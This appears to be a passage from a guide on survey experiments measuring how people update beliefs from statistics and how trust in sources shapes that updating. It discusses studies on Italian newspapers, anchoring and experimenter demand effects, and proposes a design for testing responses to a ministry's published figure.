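A person who is unsure whether a source is honest should trust it less after a surprising report, so her prior belief rightly affects how credible she finds the evidence. Druckman and McGrath therefore set too strict a standard when they propose that someone who wants to be accurate judges evidence independently of her prior. Some of the Italians who barely moved from an estimate of 50 homes in 1,000 after reading a figure of more than 800 may have trusted the source less because the figure surprised them. Burro and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with motivated reasoning, but it is also consistent with honest doubt about the number.

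The opposite mistake is to treat a large revision as a sign of good reasoning. Druckman and McGrath cite research in which people believed more strongly in climate change on unusually warm days, whatever their politics. In another study, both liberals and conservatives became less likely to believe in a scientific consensus after watching a video about a climate conspiracy. In both cases, people willingly revised their beliefs on evidence that deserved very little weight, so a researcher who judged reasoning by the size of the revision would rate the most gullible people highest.

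Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, offer another test. A Bayesian should reach the same final belief whatever order the information arrives in, so they randomised which party's endorsements of ballot propositions people learned about, and when. If the order matters, one piece of information may have changed how people wanted to interpret the rest. But people who use an expert's report first to judge the expert's credibility and then to judge the facts are also affected by the order, even without a political motive.

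### Scientific evidence in Italian newspapers

Assuming equal trust is sometimes harmless. In May 2025, Bertoni, Falco and colleagues asked 5,014 Italians about the effects of four disputed policies (*Scientific Evidence and Belief Updating in Polarized Media Environments*, 2026). Each person saw one policy without evidence and read a real research finding about each of the other three. The researchers randomly assigned whether the text said the finding had appeared in various news outlets, in a left-leaning newspaper and others, or in a right-leaning newspaper and others.

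| Research finding | Agreed with it without seeing evidence | Change after seeing evidence (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| An early retirement scheme reduced employment | 32.6% | +1.8 (not significant) |
| Immigrants with legal status committed fewer crimes | 17.5% | +11.2 |
| Weaker job protection increased employment | 14.9% | +5.3 |
| A minimum income did not make recipients with jobs work less | 43.3% | +7.8 |

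Respondents differed widely in how much they trusted the newspapers. Right-wing respondents rated the reliability of *Il Giornale*, a right-leaning paper, at 6.5 out of 10, while left-wing respondents rated it at 4.7. Yet evidence from a paper that shared a respondent's politics was no more persuasive than evidence from one that opposed them. Bertoni and colleagues suggest that people expect less bias in a newspaper's reports of outside research than in its commentary.

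The experiment is a mild test of distrust, however. The message about immigrants, for example, named different newspapers, but every version attributed the finding to Bocconi University and mentioned that other outlets had reported it. A reader who despised the newspaper could still trust the university. The result is encouraging for a statistical office whose figures reach people through partisan papers, but it doesn't show what would happen if people distrusted the office itself.

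The test could also have missed a fairly large difference between newspapers, because it could reliably detect only gaps of about 6 to 7 percentage points or more. The evidence on job protection changed the share who agreed by only 5.3 points in total, so a hostile newspaper could have removed most of that effect without the researchers noticing. Bertoni and colleagues regard differences below 6 points as too small to matter, which is hard to accept when some of the effects they report are about that size.

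The study also cannot separate types of people, because nobody answered a question about the same policy both before and after reading, and the answers recorded only whether a policy had increased something, decreased it or left it unchanged. After reading the evidence on immigrants and crime, 71% disagreed with it. Some of them may have ignored it, while others may have become less sure without changing their answer. Participants rated the newspapers' reliability only at the end, so the evidence may have affected those ratings.

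### Movement that is not learning

Anchoring or a wish to please the researcher can change people's answers without changing their beliefs. This probably happened to some extent in Argentina. As a result, someone who didn't revise their beliefs at all can appear to have given a statistic some weight.

Haaland and colleagues recommend two tests for anchoring, both of which Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia (2017) used in *Inflation Expectations, Learning, and Supermarket Prices*. One is to give people an irrelevant number and see whether their estimates move towards it. If an irrelevant number shifts the average estimate by 1 point and a real statistic shifts it by 2, about half the reaction to the statistic is probably anchoring. The other is to interview people again later, because anchoring wears off quickly.

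Mistaking anchoring for learning can greatly inflate estimates of trust. If a researcher measures a weight of 0.4 on a statistic, the person seems to give it two thirds as much weight as their prior belief. If the real weight is 0.2 and the rest is anchoring, they give it only a quarter as much.

Anchoring also makes sources look more alike than they are. Suppose people appear to give a central bank's forecast a weight of 0.5 and a minister's a weight of 0.3, but anchoring accounts for 0.2 of each. The real weights are then 0.3 and 0.1, so the bank is three times as influential as the minister, rather than about 1.7 times. The small differences between sources in the Danish experiment may therefore understate how much voters' trust mattered.

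Burro and colleagues included a question that their message about home risks should not have affected. They asked how many of 1,000 Italians who died in 2018 and 2019 had died of circulatory diseases. After reading the message, people raised this estimate by 41 and their estimate of the number of homes at risk by 156. So up to about a quarter of the main effect may have had nothing to do with learning about homes. The message might have made people gloomier, or its large percentages might have led them to give higher answers to every question. Only the people who read the message answered these questions a second time, so some of the change could also have come from being asked twice.

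Two months later, half of the original 300 participants took a follow-up survey. Those who had read the message gave much the same estimates of home risk as those who hadn't, and Burro and colleagues conclude that the effect had disappeared. But with only 150 people, the margin of error is wide enough that more than half of the original rise could have survived. Individual answers are better evidence that the effect faded, because people's first estimates predicted their follow-up answers and their revised estimates added almost nothing to the prediction.

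If people still give a different answer in a follow-up survey a month later, without being shown the figure again, they have probably learned something. An effect that fades is harder to interpret, because the first reaction may have been spurious or people may have forgotten something they believed.

Researchers can test whether participants are trying to please them by openly telling some of them which answer they expect. According to Haaland and colleagues, people respond only moderately to this. Political loyalty may distort answers more. Studies have found that Democrats and Republicans give more similar estimates of the unemployment rate when they are paid for accuracy, so part of the usual gap is probably a show of support for a party. But payment may also encourage people to look up the official figure, and it can't correct answers about trust in the same way, because there is no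 right answer to reward.

### Designing a better experiment

Researchers studying how people respond to the ministry's 2% could avoid many of these problems by running a separate survey a few weeks before anyone sees the figure. They could ask how honest and how competent people consider several institutions, including the ministry. The figure could not influence these answers, and the delay would make the questions less likely to put people on their guard. It is also worth asking at the end how credible people found the information, as Haaland and colleagues recommend, because people may trust a ministry in general but doubt one particular number.

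The main survey would ask for a best guess and a range, both for the average person and for the respondent. Some people might then stick to their first answers to seem consistent, as the residents of Fortaleza may have done. Haaland and colleagues cite two studies in which asking for a prior made little difference to the results, but the researchers could reduce the risk further by asking for the second estimate in another form, such as cases per 1,000 instead of a percentage. Respondents would also be less likely to copy the number in the message.

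Next, each person would read one of two true figures from one of two publishers, with the figure and the publisher each chosen at random. The two figures might come from surveys in different years. Because everyone reads a figure about the disease, a difference between the groups can't come from attention to the disease alone. Varying both the figure and the publisher shows, as it did in Argentina, whether people ignore a distrusted source or correct its figures. The figures should differ from what most people believe, or there will be little change in belief to measure, but an extreme figure may make people distrust the publisher.

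Two publishers can differ in expertise as well as honesty. Rafkin and colleagues, whose work the guide describes, changed the credibility of a single source by reminding some Americans how inconsistent the government had been about Covid-19. Those people revised their beliefs about the number of deaths less than others did, and reported less trust in the government.

The researchers would then check that people could repeat the figure, and follow up one to eight weeks later to see what lasted. Haaland and Roth disguised their follow-up as an unrelated study, with a general invitation, a new consent form and questions on other subjects first, so that people had no reason to repeat an answer they thought the researchers wanted. A longer delay is a stricter test, but more people drop out, and distrustful people may drop out first.

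The main drawback is the number of participants needed. Comparing a figure's effect on trusting and distrustful people requires a sample about four times as large as measuring its average effect, if the two groups are the same size and the difference between the effects on them is as large as the average effect. A ministry that only wants to know whether its leaflet works can skip most of these steps and compare people who received it with people who did not. It should still ask beforehand who distrusts the ministry and who is most mistaken about the risk, and check whether the leaflet changed their minds too.
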